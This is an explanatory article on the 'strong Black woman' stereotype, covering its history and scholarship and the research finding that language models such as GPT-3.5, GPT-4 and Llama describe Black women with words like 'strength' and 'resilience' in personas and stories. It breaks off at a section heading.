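# The "Strong Black Woman" Stereotype in Fiction Written by Language Models

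## What is the "strong Black woman" stereotype?

The strong Black woman stereotype is the belief that Black women are naturally strong, self-reliant, emotionally restrained and devoted to caring for others. It developed in the United States, and Black feminist writers have debated it since the 1970s. Unlike most racial stereotypes, it sounds like praise, and many Black women see it as an ideal to live up to.

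Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have produced a version of this stereotype when researchers asked them to write fiction. In *Clustering Discourses*, Bonil, Gondim and colleagues (2025) collected 2,100 short stories in Portuguese about Black and white women from LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Three kinds of story dominated: a woman overcomes social hardship, draws near-mythical power from her ancestors, or finds fulfilment as an individual. The first two kinds tended to have Black heroines, while the third tended to have white ones. Few researchers have studied this subject, and most of their evidence comes from models from 2022 to 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

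### Components

Scholars usually break the stereotype into emotional restraint, independence and caretaking. A strong Black woman hides her grief and fear. She manages without help and does not ask for any, yet she takes on other people's problems as if they were her own. In her book *When Chickenheads Come Home to Roost*, the writer Joan Morgan summed this up as a rule to "handle it alone, quietly, and with dignity", however bad things get (quoted in Bareti, *Not Yours*).

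Many Black women are strong, but the belief that they are "naturally" strong is a stereotype. People who hold it assume a woman is strong because she is Black and female, before they know anything about her, and they leave little room for the days when she is not.

The most detailed account comes from a health researcher. Woods-Giscombé (2010), in *Superwoman Schema*, held eight focus groups with 48 African American women in a city in the south-eastern United States between December 2006 and June 2007. The women were between 19 and 72 years old, and their schooling ran from unfinished high school to doctorates. They talked about stress, about how their mothers and grandmothers had coped with it, and about what a "Strong Black Woman" or "Black Superwoman" is. From the transcripts Woods-Giscombé drew a schema, meaning a mental template of how one ought to be, with five parts:

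- **An obligation to manifest strength.** Women felt they had to look strong for children, parents and friends, sometimes because their mothers had come through worse.
- **An obligation to suppress emotions.** They kept feelings for private moments or for prayer. Some thought that showing them was weak, others that it would burden people.
- **Resistance to being vulnerable or dependent.** Help came with strings attached, or gave someone an opening to hurt them.
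- **Determination to succeed despite limited resources.** They worked late, gave up sleep and held themselves to very high standards, often as the first in the family to get so far.
- **An obligation to help others.** Family, church and community groups kept handing them responsibilities, and they found it hard to say no.

The women attributed all this to the history of racial and gender oppression, the example of their foremothers, their own experiences of disappointment or abuse, and their faith. Woods-Giscombé recruited them in a single metropolitan area with flyers for a study of stress, so her results can't be used to estimate how many Black women think this way. But the participants were clearly familiar with the idea, since in every group but one they brought up strength or the Superwoman before the moderator did.

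The schema describes the demands a Black woman makes of herself. It overlaps with the stereotype, which describes what other people assume about her. A language model has no upbringing or family from which to learn these demands, so its stories can show only the stereotype, even where they use the schema's vocabulary.

### From slavery to *Sister Citizen*

Enslaved Black women in the United States generally did the same work as men. Well-off white Americans of the nineteenth century prized a "true womanhood" of piety, purity, submissiveness and domesticity, a standard no woman working in the fields could meet. Slaveholders needed to justify how they treated Black women, so they portrayed them as able to endure it. In one portrayal, Black women bore children as easily as animals do. In another, the Mammy, they were happy to serve.

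In an interview with Christianity Today, the theologian and clinical psychologist Chanequa Walker-Barnes traced the stereotype itself to the Black women's clubs of the late nineteenth century, many of which met in churches. White Americans were openly disparaging Black women's morals, and the clubs responded with the image of a woman as ladylike as any white woman and as strong as any Black man, who could march for justice and look after her family without faltering. Woods-Giscombé also points to economic need, since discrimination kept many Black men from earning enough to support a household, and women became breadwinners as well as mothers.

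These accounts disagree about whether slaveholders or Black women themselves created the image. They can both be right if the demand placed on Black women is distinguished from the ideal of strength. Slavery and segregation forced the labour on Black women, who later created an honourable image of themselves based on having endured it.

The belief that Black women are indestructible has also made it easier to blame them. In 1965 a US government report by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, *The Negro Family*, popularised the thesis of a Black "matriarchy", in which domineering mothers shared the blame for the troubles of Black families. The critic Michele Wallace challenged this thinking in *Black Macho and the Myth of the Superwoman* (1978). In a passage reprinted by Nasty Women Writers, Wallace describes the superwoman of the title as having "inordinate strength" and being able to tolerate unusual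 amounts of misery and heavy, distasteful work. According to Ms.'s *Black History Month* (2011), Wallace argued that the Black nationalist movement held women partly responsible for Black men's failure to take charge of their situation.

The book made Wallace famous and widely disliked. Beverly Guy-Sheftall, a scholar of women's studies, told Diverse that it was "largely demonized", mostly by Black readers, and that critics dismissed it as man-hating. *How I Saw It Then, How I See It Now* (Shin, 2015) contains part of a later foreword in which Wallace discussed the controversy and how her views had changed.

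The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins developed a general theory of stereotypes of Black women in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). She called them "controlling images", which powerful groups create or exploit to make racism, sexism and poverty look like ordinary, inevitable parts of life. For example, people who believe that Black mothers are too domineering can blame them for their families' poverty and ignore poor schools and low wages. Collins argued that these images can outlast the conditions that produced them because they keep serving the same purpose. A language model that learns from old text could pass on such an image even after people have forgotten its original use.

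Political scientist Melissa Harris-Perry compares living among such images to trying to stand upright in a crooked room. The metaphor, which appears in Truthout's extract from her 2011 book *Sister Citizen*, comes from a psychology experiment in which people sat in a crooked chair in a crooked room and were asked to straighten up. Some aligned themselves with the room and reported that they were upright while leaning by as much as 35 degrees. Harris-Perry argues that Black women have to find the vertical among slanted images of themselves, and being strong is one way to do it. A review in Ms. quotes her describing the strong Black woman as a shield against shaming stereotypes, but "a shield full of holes", because it gives other people a new way to misread Black women.

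Walker-Barnes cites the bereaved mothers who appeared on stage at the 2016 Democratic National Convention as an example of such a misreading. She told Christianity Today that audiences would love them as long as they stayed composed, but that they would stop being heroes if they broke down and showed their grief and rage.

### Mammy, Jezebel and the angry Black woman

The Mammy is one of three older images that are easy to confuse with the strong Black woman. She is a loyal domestic servant who loves her white employers' children more than her own. Both figures are patient and take care of others, but the Mammy serves a white household and accepts her place in it, while the strong Black woman works for her own family and community, often against racism.

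The Jezebel stereotype portrays Black women as promiscuous and manipulative, and white men used it to excuse sexual exploitation. The strong Black woman stereotype has almost nothing in common with it, and portrays Black women as respectable partly because Black clubwomen tried to refute the Jezebel image.

The angry Black woman, or Sapphire, is a stereotype of a loud, hostile and domineering woman. She is the strong Black woman without the emotional restraint, and observers who see a woman as strong can start to see her as angry when she raises her voice. Collins's own list of controlling images does not include the angry Black woman (Public Seminar, 2016). The closest image on the list is the matriarch, a bad mother who emasculates men and whose strength is treated as a defect.

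When Harris-Perry asked 43 Black women in Chicago, New York and Oakland to list the myths that other people believe about them, the groups independently settled on Mammy, Jezebel and Sapphire. Strength was not among them, but it came up in defense of Black women. According to the Truthout extract, one professional woman in her fifties complained that Black men call Black women bossy, and replied that Black women are the backbone of the family and "the backbone has got to be strong".

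### Why many women claim it

The stereotype is hard to simply condemn, because women in Woods-Giscombé's focus groups said that being strong had helped them survive with dignity, feed their children, and create opportunities for others in the Black community. Several spoke of strength with both pride and resentment. One said that society, relationships and the past all force a Black woman to be strong, and that this is "really annoying as hell".

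Harris-Perry remarked in a Tulane University news item that anyone who wants to compliment a Black woman should "call her strong". In *Strong, Black, and Woman*, Browdy studied five Black women who call themselves strong and define the word for themselves. An outsider who calls it a mere stereotype overlooks their part in giving it meaning. According to a summary of survey research in *Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention*, some parts of the superwoman schema are associated with anxiety, depression and stress, and others with resilience and ethnic pride.

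Walker-Barnes told Christianity Today that she does not teach women to see the strong Black woman as evil, because she recognises it as a coping strategy. She compares it to armour, which a woman should put on in a hostile setting and take off at home. The trouble starts when the armour is mistaken for the woman's personality. The same mistake can occur in fiction when a character stays composed under attack and has no private scenes in which she can let that composure go.

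### How a language model comes to write a story

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, hundreds of times for a short story. The text that a user gives the model to answer or continue is called the prompt. Because the software picks tokens partly by chance, the same prompt produces a different story each time, so researchers run it many times and look for what recurs.

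The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, the model predicts each next word in its training data, an enormous collection of books, web pages and other text. After each prediction, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable next time. If texts about Black women often mention strength and ancestors, those words will become more probable after "a Black woman", without anyone writing a rule for it.

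The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate and rate the answers it gives, and further training makes it more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. Developers also use this stage to discourage insults and slurs, but stereotypes learned in the first stage can remain. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Sun (2023) found that models of the time were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that matched the stereotype of a person's gender, and attributed this to imbalances in the training data that human feedback had not removed.

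In social science, a positive stereotype is a generalisation about a group that sounds like praise but still limits how people see its members. Walker-Barnes applies this term to the strong Black woman. Positive stereotypes are hard to detect when testing models, because software that looks for hostile language will not flag words like "resilient" or "graceful".

The strong Black woman is a clear example of an intersectional stereotype, one about people who belong to several groups at once and whose treatment can't be predicted from race or gender alone. American culture has cast white women as delicate and Black men as threatening, and combining those two images would not produce the strong Black woman.

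The last two terms are "marked" and "unmarked." *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) takes them from linguistics, where an English plural is marked by its final -s and the singular, with no ending, is unmarked. American writers usually mention a character's race when the character is not white and leave it out when she is, so Black is a marked group and white is the unmarked one that readers assume by default. A marked identity tends to overshadow the rest of the character, and a story that identifies its heroine as Black easily becomes a story about her being Black.

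### How to recognise the stereotype in a story

The scholarship on the stereotype and the story types that Bonil and colleagues found suggest four traits to look for.

| Trait | What it looks like in a story | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited strength | The heroine's power comes from her grandmothers, her ancestors or her people | A grandmother teaches her to repair clocks |
| Racism as the plot | Prejudice is the main obstacle, and the story is over when she defeats it | Racism is one fact of her life among others |
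| Endurance without help | She bears hardship alone and keeps her composure | She gets tired, loses her temper and phones her sister |
| Duty to inspire | Her success matters because it lifts up girls like her or the whole community | She is pleased with herself, and a neighbour notices |

The first trait resembles the "lessons from foremothers" in the focus groups, but it is treated almost as if it were inherited by blood. Endurance without help combines emotional restraint and independence. The duty to inspire is a fictional form of the obligation to help others.

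A story can have a strong Black heroine without using the stereotype. Suppose a Black woman captains a ferry through a storm. She succeeds because she has twenty years of practice. She is frightened, she radios the coastguard, and afterwards she quarrels with her brother about the insurance. She is strong, but she has none of the four traits, and she could be white without changing a line of the story. Suppose instead that she hears her ancestors in the wind, remembers every man who said a Black woman could not command a ship, and brings the boat in so that the girls on the quay will know they can do it too. This version would not work with a white captain, because its only source of tension is her race and sex.

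The substitution test has limits. A story about a Black woman in the civil rights movement would fail it and might still be honest historical fiction. How to interpret a failure depends on whether the prompt called for a plot about racism. A request for a story about segregation does, but if the user asks only for a story about a Black woman, the model has introduced the racism itself.

A single story doesn't prove much, even if it has all four traits, since a human author could write the same story for good reasons. The stereotype shows across many stories, when a model repeatedly gives these traits to Black women and seldom to anyone else. Any count will also depend on how many traits a story must have to qualify, since a rule that accepts one trait will find far more instances than a rule that requires three.

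## How do models describe a Black woman when asked to?

The simplest way to find out what a model associates with Black women is to ask it to describe one. A description has no plot, and software can compare hundreds of them word by word. Cheng and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind, *Marked Personas*, on text they collected from OpenAI's models in December 2022 and May 2023. In the paper, a persona is a short description of an imagined person that a model or a human writes on request.

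### The 2,700 personas

The researchers combined five racial or ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to make 15 groups. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six prompts about each group and ran each prompt 15 times per model. This produced 90 personas per group from each model, or 2,700 in all. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the results show how models wrote in the first months of the chatbot boom.

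The shortest prompt was "Describe a Black woman", repeated with each of the other labels. Others asked the model to imagine being a Black woman, or to write in the first person. The longest, taken from an earlier study, told the writer to convince readers that a Black woman had written the paragraph, without stating it outright. This encourages stereotypes, because a writer who can't name the group has to hint at it. Cheng and colleagues recognised the problem and relied mostly on plainer wording. They found no significant differences between the prompts in the most distinctive words, so the results don't depend on one leading prompt.

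In one persona written by GPT-4, a Black woman looks in the mirror and sees "an unspoken strength and resilience" in her eyes. She calls her hair a crown "passed down to me from generations of strong Black women". In another, a white man looks in the mirror and notices that his pale skin reddens if he is careless with sunscreen, and that his eyes look brighter on sunny days.

GPT-3.5 went further, describing a Black woman who comes from "a long line of warrior women" who faced oppression before her. She has had many struggles of her own, fights every day for herself and her community, calls out racism and hopes her story will inspire others. The white man it described in answer to the same prompt walks his dog, swims in a lake, plays the guitar and reads in his favourite chair. The contrast was starker in an older version of GPT-3.5, which described a white man who works in an office, plays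 tennis and has a wife and two kids, but called its Black woman "everything that a Black woman should be" and gave her no job, hobby or family.

GPT-3.5's warrior descendant clearly has three of the four traits that mark the stereotype in fiction: inherited strength, racism as the main obstacle and a duty to inspire. The fourth, endurance without help, is less clear, because she has kept going through everything but we don't learn whether anyone helped her.

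Cheng and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their findings, and some personas of other women resemble them. In one GPT-3.5 persona, an Asian woman also names resilience as her strength and wants to be a role model for generations to come. The researchers had to compare all the personas at once to find out what was typical of those describing Black women.

### How Marked Words picks out a word

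Marked Words, the statistical half of the study, identifies the words that a model uses significantly more for a marked group than for the unmarked groups, which the researchers took to be white people and men. Many earlier tests instead counted how often a model used stereotypes from a list, so they could find only what was already on it.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) developed this calculation to find the words that distinguish the sides in a political conflict. A word's odds are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of all the other words. To test whether "resilience" is typical of Black women, the researcher divides the word's odds in the personas of Black women by its odds in the personas of white people, then takes the natural logarithm of the result. Zero means the word is equally common in both sets, and a positive number means it is more common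 for Black women.

Raw odds are unreliable for rare words. If "trombone" occurred three times in one set and never in the other, the ratio would be infinite, though three trombones could easily be chance. The method therefore adds some imaginary text to both sets before comparing them. This extra text, which statisticians call the prior, takes its word frequencies from the rest of the dataset. It pulls the two sets towards each other, most strongly for words with few real occurrences, and this is why the result is called a smoothed log-odds ratio. In symbols:

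δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

Here y₁ is the number of times the word occurs in the personas of Black women, and n₁ is the total number of words in those personas. y₂ and n₂ are the same counts for the comparison group, a is the word's count in the prior, and A is the size of the prior. The square root estimates how much δ would vary by chance, and z expresses the difference in units of that variation. Cheng and colleagues kept only words with a z above 1.96. If the groups did not really differ in their use of a word, z would still be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time by chance.

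Suppose, as an invented example, that "resilience" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 5 times in 10,000 words about white people, and 10 times in the prior's 10,000 words. Adding the prior raises the counts to 50 and 15 and both totals to 20,000. The odds are then 50 to 19,950 and 15 to 19,985. Their ratio is about 3.3, down from 8 before smoothing, and its logarithm is about 1.21. Dividing that by the square root of 1/50 + 1/15, which is about 0.29, gives a z of about 4.1, well above the threshold. The three trombones, with one occurrence in the prior, would get a z of only 1.2.

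For an intersectional group, a word has to pass this test twice. "Resilience" must be significantly more common for Black women than for white people and, in a separate comparison, than for men. If it occurred 25 times in 10,000 words about men, z for the comparison with men would be about 1.6, and the word would not make the list.

The double test never compares Black women with white women directly, because the white personas include men and nonbinary people. A word that a model uses for Black people of every gender can still pass, because the male personas come from all five racial groups and only a fifth of them are Black men. A high z also doesn't show how many personas contain the word. Forty uses of "resilience" could come from 40 personas with one use each, or from 10 personas with four each.

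As a check, the researchers also looked for distinctive words using a classifier (a program that learns to sort texts into groups) and a standard measure of the distance between two sets of word frequencies. Both methods found much the same words.

### The words for Black women

Cheng and colleagues published word lists for three models. The table includes every word that passed both tests for Black women in those models and groups the words by subject. The third model, ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had adapted for conversation.

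| Model | Character and bearing | Looks | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (December 2022) | strength, resilient | beautiful | her, she, woman |
| GPT-4 (May 2023) | strength, resilience, grace | beauty, beautiful, natural, ebony, braids, curls, coils, coily, twists, crown, prints | african, gravity, women, her |
| ChatGPT (May 2023) | strength, intelligent, grace | beauty, beautiful, natural, curly, braids, face, lips, smile, full, glows | black, woman, women, she, her, world, room, that |

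Only "her", "beautiful" and "strength" are on all three lists, so strength is the only character trait that every model associated with Black women. "Resilient" or "resilience" is on two. But most of GPT-4's list is about looks, especially hair. Even "gravity" probably refers to hair, since the woman at the mirror has curls in a "gravity-defying halo". This is partly because the prompts asked for descriptions, and anyone describing a person is likely to begin with her appearance. The lists are good evidence that the models associated Black women with strength, but they don't show that the descriptions were mainly about strength.

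ChatGPT's list rests on less text than the others. It often declined to answer, and for four of the six prompts between 67% and 100% of its replies contained the phrase "language model", usually as part of an explanation that describing someone by race promotes stereotyping. The researchers therefore analysed only the two prompts that it always answered. (They also proposed that models should refuse such requests on principle.)

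ChatGPT showed the sharpest contrast between Black and white personas. The words that distinguished its Black personas, of all genders, were largely about discrimination and struggle, including "racism", "discrimination", "systemic", "fight", "prove", "challenges" and "resilience". The words that distinguished its white personas were about leisure, work and family, including "hiking", "camping", "golf", "finance", "marketing", "restaurants", "married" and "kids". GPT-3.5's words for Black personas also suggest public duty, with "community", "justice", "leader" and "difference". Because these lists combine women with men and nonbinary people, they can't show how much of this pattern was specific to women.

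Cheng and colleagues also charted the share of personas in each group that contained "resilient" or "resilience". The words appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. The chart pools all the groups in which fewer than a tenth of personas contained either word, apparently including white men.

### The comparison with human writers

A model might stereotype Black women no more than the people who wrote its training data do. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared the personas with human descriptions that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had collected for *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022). Black and white Americans, recruited through an online research platform, had each described themselves as they were and then as a person of the other race. The human writers also stereotyped, and the descriptions in which white participants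 imagined being Black contained the most stereotypes and generalisations.

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' personas with the human texts by counting what percentage of the words in each came from lists of attributes that Americans associate with Black and white people. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau had published these lists in 2013. The personas contained a higher percentage of the listed words than the human texts did.

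The human writers, however, used a wider range of stereotypes, including some insulting ones. The models used only the words on the list that sound neutral or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic". "Criminal", "lazy", "violent", "uneducated", "ghetto" and half a dozen similar words never appeared in the generated personas. On an automatic scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. These personas came from neutral prompts, and the models' descriptions turned negative when the prompt asked for a person whom the writer disliked.

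In the same count, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. The difference came from "tall" and "athletic," which GPT-3.5 also often used to describe white men, so the higher count doesn't show that it stereotyped white people as Black.

The result mainly shows how little a word list can detect. On this list, "athletic" counts as a Black stereotype no matter whom it describes, and a count of single words misses descriptions such as a crown of hair inherited from generations of strong women. These flaws also weaken the comparison with people, which depends on the same list. It is fair to conclude that the models used more of the listed words than people did and avoided the negative ones. It is less certain whether they stereotyped Black women more than people do, especially since the comparison was between Black and white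 personas and did not examine Black women separately.

### What the experiment left out

*Marked Personas* covers only English text, and the researchers interpreted its word lists in light of American stereotypes. They fully tested only OpenAI's models. They also tried two openly available models, OPT and BLOOM, but these couldn't produce a coherent description of a single person. The paper includes a smaller test with stories. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's efforts against bias had caused some of the flattery, but this was a guess because the company had not published its methods.

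The most important limit is that every prompt named the person's race, so the experiment can't show how often a Black woman would appear when a user asked only for a nurse or a lawyer. A much larger study, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), covers that case. It collected more than 1.5 million personas of workers in 41 American occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, without specifying race. Black workers were almost absent from many occupations. A user who never mentions race may therefore see few stereotyped Black women simply because the models produce few Black women.

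### Later studies that repeated the test

The closest repetition, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), used newer models from other developers. It covered the same 15 groups with five open models, which anyone can download and run: two Llama models from Meta, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI and one Gemma model from Google. The researchers asked for self-descriptions and social media bios, collected 100 responses to each persona prompt, and analyzed them with Marked Words.

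The models still described Black women with words about strength. The ten most frequent marked words for Black women were "african", "sister", "strength", "daughter", "resilience", "resilient", "rich", "justice", "unapologetically" and "ancestors". For white women they included "blonde", "yoga", "slender" and "approachable", and for white men "computer", "beer" and "honesty". Lutz and colleagues called the pattern a "narrative of imposed resilience". The result holds for models from three other developers, so it can't be specific to OpenAI's models.

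"Resilience", "strength" and "justice" were among the top ten words for both Black women and Black men. "Ancestors" and "unapologetically" appeared only on the women's list, and "community" and "proud" only on the men's.

Lutz and colleagues set out mainly to test the effect of prompt wording. Some of their prompts named the group outright, while others used a surname and title, such as "Ms. Smalls", or a mock interview in which the imagined person had already stated her race and gender in earlier answers. Compared with naming the group, both alternatives significantly reduced the share of Black personas with words like "resilience" and "strength" in all five models. The same model may thus produce the stereotype much less when the prompt is worded differently, even if it is about the same kind of person.

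Some of the improvement from using surnames, though, may have come from models failing to identify the person as a Black American. The researchers used surnames that are common among Black people in the United States, but models sometimes didn't make that association. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format is better evidence because its prompt still stated the person's race.

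The number of marked words was not significantly higher for Black personas than for white ones in any of the five models, but it was for Hispanic personas in four. Black personas were therefore not the most heavily stereotyped by this measure, although the stereotype they had was the familiar one. Among these five models, larger size did not bring better results. Two of the largest, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worst overall, while the small OLMo-2-7B did best.

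### A new comparison with real people

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people instead of using a word list. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, covering their aspirations, values, skills and an average day. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions, instructing each model to answer as a person of a given race. Some prompts gave only the race, and others added age, gender, occupation and further details. The last responses date from May 2025, and the experiment produced 1,512 personas.

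The words that distinguished the models' Black personas from their white ones included "resilience", "justice", "uplift", "community", "atlanta" and "jazz". For the 28 Black participants, the words that distinguished them from the white participants included "skills", "analytical", "career", "tech" and "friendly". In a separate ranking of characteristic words, "resilience" was in the top 15 for the models' Black personas and for no other group, human or artificial. The models still centred the portrait on race when the prompt included an occupation and other personal details.

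The models' Black personas were also more alike than their white ones. The researchers measured how much the texts about each group differed in meaning, with higher scores for greater variety. When the prompt gave only race, the models scored 1.39 for Black personas and 1.68 for white ones. When people described themselves, the scores were almost equal, at 1.88 for Black participants and 1.92 for white participants.

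Part of the gap between humans and models comes from the design. The models were told to be Black, but the human participants were not told to write as members of a race, and the survey was presented to them as a study of self-description. People given an instruction like the models' may well use stereotypes too, as the descriptions of imagined Black selves from 2022 suggest. The contrast with real self-descriptions matters most when personas replace real people, for example in product testing. It is weaker evidence that models stereotype more than a human novelist would. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report their results by race, so they can't isolate Black women.

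They call the flattering tone "benevolent bias". A summary of the study by Penn State, where most of the researchers work, defines this as polite or positive language that gets past bias filters. However, models tend to write flattering personas in general. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reported that personas became more positive as models filled in more of the details, with "proud", "love", "family" and "community" among the common words. A cheerful tone therefore doesn't by itself make a persona a positive stereotype. The kind of praise is better evidence, since the models described Black people as resilient and white people as honest.

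A 2025 study by Sethi and others, cited by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, detected no significant linguistic bias in model-written personas. Its result may differ from those of other studies partly because the measures differ. A text can easily pass a test for varied or pleasant language even though a comparison between groups would flag it.

### Work, service and hardship

Several recent studies found parts of the strong Black woman stereotype without looking for it. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini made 64% of Black characters community organisers, compared with 48% of Hispanic characters. Community organising resembles the obligation to help others that is part of the stereotype.

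*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined a different task, in which models summarised the life stories of real people. The summaries shifted the emphasis towards work for Black women and towards leisure for white women. Even when working from a real life instead of inventing a character, then, the models emphasised its more strenuous side if the person was a Black woman. However, Llama's summaries significantly increased the language of dominance and control for Black men, so strength in that sense was not a female trait.

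*Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a study of poetry, offers weaker support. "Resilience" was the second most frequent word when ChatGPT described the poet Maya Angelou and her work, and the sixth for DeepSeek. It was not among Claude's top six. The word may just be accurate, since Angelou wrote a great deal about surviving hardship, and the study had no white poet for comparison.

Other tasks produce much less flattering portraits than those of 2023. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models imitated recorded interviews with speakers of African American English, and researchers read ten interviews from each set. Many of the imaginary speakers came from single-parent homes in rough neighborhoods, and poverty and violence were common. The strong Black woman appears in these interviews as a supporting character. Gemma gave one speaker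 a mother who "was a pillar" and worked hard at the post office, and a father who was often absent. The passage praises the mother but repeats an old stereotype about Black fathers. GPT-4o had another speaker mentor young Black girls.

There is less evidence that models describe Black women as emotionally restrained. The persona lists often mention strength but almost never mention hiding one's feelings. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), GPT, Llama, Claude and Nemotron models predicted how people of different races, genders and ages would react to news headlines. They assigned more negative emotion to Black personas than to white ones. In a check on 558 of the headlines, this difference was significant in 80 of 92 comparisons. Most of the models also predicted more negative reactions for women than for men. Models that describe a Black woman as strong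 may therefore still predict that the news will upset her more than it would upset a white man.

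## What happens to Black women in the stories models write?

Two groups of researchers have looked closely at what happens to Black women in stories written by language models. *Marked Personas* ends with a short test using stories, and a Brazilian team read 82 stories by hand.

### Delilah Washington and Jack

After generating the personas, Cheng and colleagues generated 30 stories about each of the same 15 groups, or 450 in all. One prompt was "Write a story about a Black woman" and the other asked for a story with a Black woman as the main character, with the label changed for each group. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the stories. Its appendix includes three of them, one each about a Black woman, an Asian woman and a white man.

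In one story, the Black woman is Delilah Washington, who grew up in a large city and saw plenty of racism. She is an executive assistant at a media company and has worked her way up despite her colleagues' comments. She is one of the most talented people in the office, and she uses her success to prove everyone wrong. Then she gets a chance at a promotion that usually goes to white men. She does her best and, to her surprise, gets the job.

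The white man, Jack, is "an ordinary man, but he had a dream" of seeing the world. He saves up, says goodbye to his family and sets off. He meets people with other beliefs, takes risks, and discovers a strength he didn't know he had. When he comes home, he appreciates his life and community more.

Jack and Delilah both work hard and turn out to be strong. Jack finds his strength on a journey he chose, and nobody stands in his way. But Delilah needs hers from the first paragraph because of other people's prejudice, and her story would have almost no plot without the racism.

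The Black heroine clearly has one of the stereotype's four traits, a plot about racism, and probably a second, endurance without help, since no friend or relative appears. Her ancestors play no part, and no young girls look up to her. The Asian heroine, Li Hua, comes closer to inherited strength, because she draws on her Asian heritage for motivation as she has to keep proving herself at a New York technology firm, where she becomes one of the top engineers.

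The appendix has no story about a white woman, so the contrast between Delilah and Jack could come from gender as much as from race. A white woman in the same office might also have had to prove everyone wrong.

### The missing words

Cheng and colleagues then ran Marked Words, their test for distinctive vocabulary, on all the stories. They concluded that the "myth of resilience" had carried over from the personas into fiction. As evidence, they cited the terms "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard", which they said defined stories about marked groups, "especially women of color".

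The appendix lists the words that passed the test for each group. The table below shows those words, excluding names, pronouns and labels such as "black" and "latina".

| Characters | Distinctive words in the stories |
|---|---|
| Black women | none |
| Black characters of all genders | none |
| White characters of all genders | none |
| Latine characters of all genders | hard, worked, determined, business, mexico, mexican, united, states |
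| Asian characters of all genders | martial, arts, china, beijing, shanghai |
| Middle Eastern characters of all genders | village, culture, desert |
| Women of all races | career, independent, dreams |

The full list for Black women is "her", "she", "black" and "sheila". "Determined", "worked" and "hard" are on the list for Latine characters, and "dreams" is on the list for women in general. "Strength" and "resilience" are on none of the lists. A classifier that the researchers used as a cross-check picked out "career" for Black women, along with names such as Calista and Lashauna, but "career" did not pass the main test.

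The claim about resilience in stories is much weaker for Black women than the result for personas, where "strength" passed the test for every model. The resilience claim fits Latine characters best.

The small sample is one reason. Cheng and colleagues had 90 personas of Black women from each main model but only 30 stories, and Delilah's story is less than 200 words long. If the others were of similar length, the 30 stories total about 6,000 words.

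It is hard for a word to pass the test with so little text. Suppose, for example, that every story had 200 words, and "resilience" occurred six times in the 30 stories about Black women, six times in the 90 about white characters, and 30 times in the remaining 330. The word would be three times as common for Black women as for white characters, but its z would be only about 0.7, far below the threshold of 1.96. Now suppose that two or three of the stories about Black women had a heroine called Sheila and used her name 20 times between them, while the name never occurred in the white stories and occurred only twice in the rest. Its z would be about 3.5. Names fill the lists because a story repeats them often enough for them to pass easily.

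Counting words can also miss what a story is about. Delilah has a "fierce determination" and is "hard-working", but a program that matches exact words doesn't count these as "determined" or "worked hard". Her story is plainly about a Black woman overcoming racism, yet it adds nothing to the counts of the words chosen to detect that theme. The nearly empty list is therefore poor evidence that the stories were free of the stereotype, and someone would have to read them to find out.

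### Reading 82 stories

*Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025) examines how a new set of stories builds up a biased picture, for example through adjectives or focus. It also examines how the experiences open to Black women in these stories differ from those open to white women. The team includes linguists and computer scientists, several of whom also worked on the study of 2,100 stories.

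The team prompted the models, in Portuguese or English, to "Write a short story about a Black woman" or "a white woman". They collected 82 stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English. Of these, 38 came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 30 from two versions of Sabiá, a model adapted to Portuguese by the Brazilian company Maritaca, and 14 from two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3. The excerpts in the paper date from May to December 2024.

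The researchers used the public chat pages, because they wanted the stories that a schoolchild or any other ordinary user would get. They analysed them with a French tradition of discourse analysis associated with the philosopher Michel Pêcheux, which treats word choice as a trace of history and power. In plain words, the analysis had five steps:

1. The analyst read all the stories and noted the themes that stood out.
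2. The analyst picked out passages that expressed a theme. In one LLaMA story, for instance, the heroine knows that others need role models who reached their goals "regardless of their color or origin", and this counted as inspiration.
3. The analyst compared the passages across stories, models and languages to see which meanings kept coming back.
4. For each recurring meaning, the analyst settled on a reference passage to represent it.
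5. The analyst interpreted the reference passages in the light of history and society, including slavery and racism.

The other members of the team discussed and checked the interpretations. The method resembles how a literary critic compares several novels, with the added step of recording which passages support each claim.

### The Black heroine

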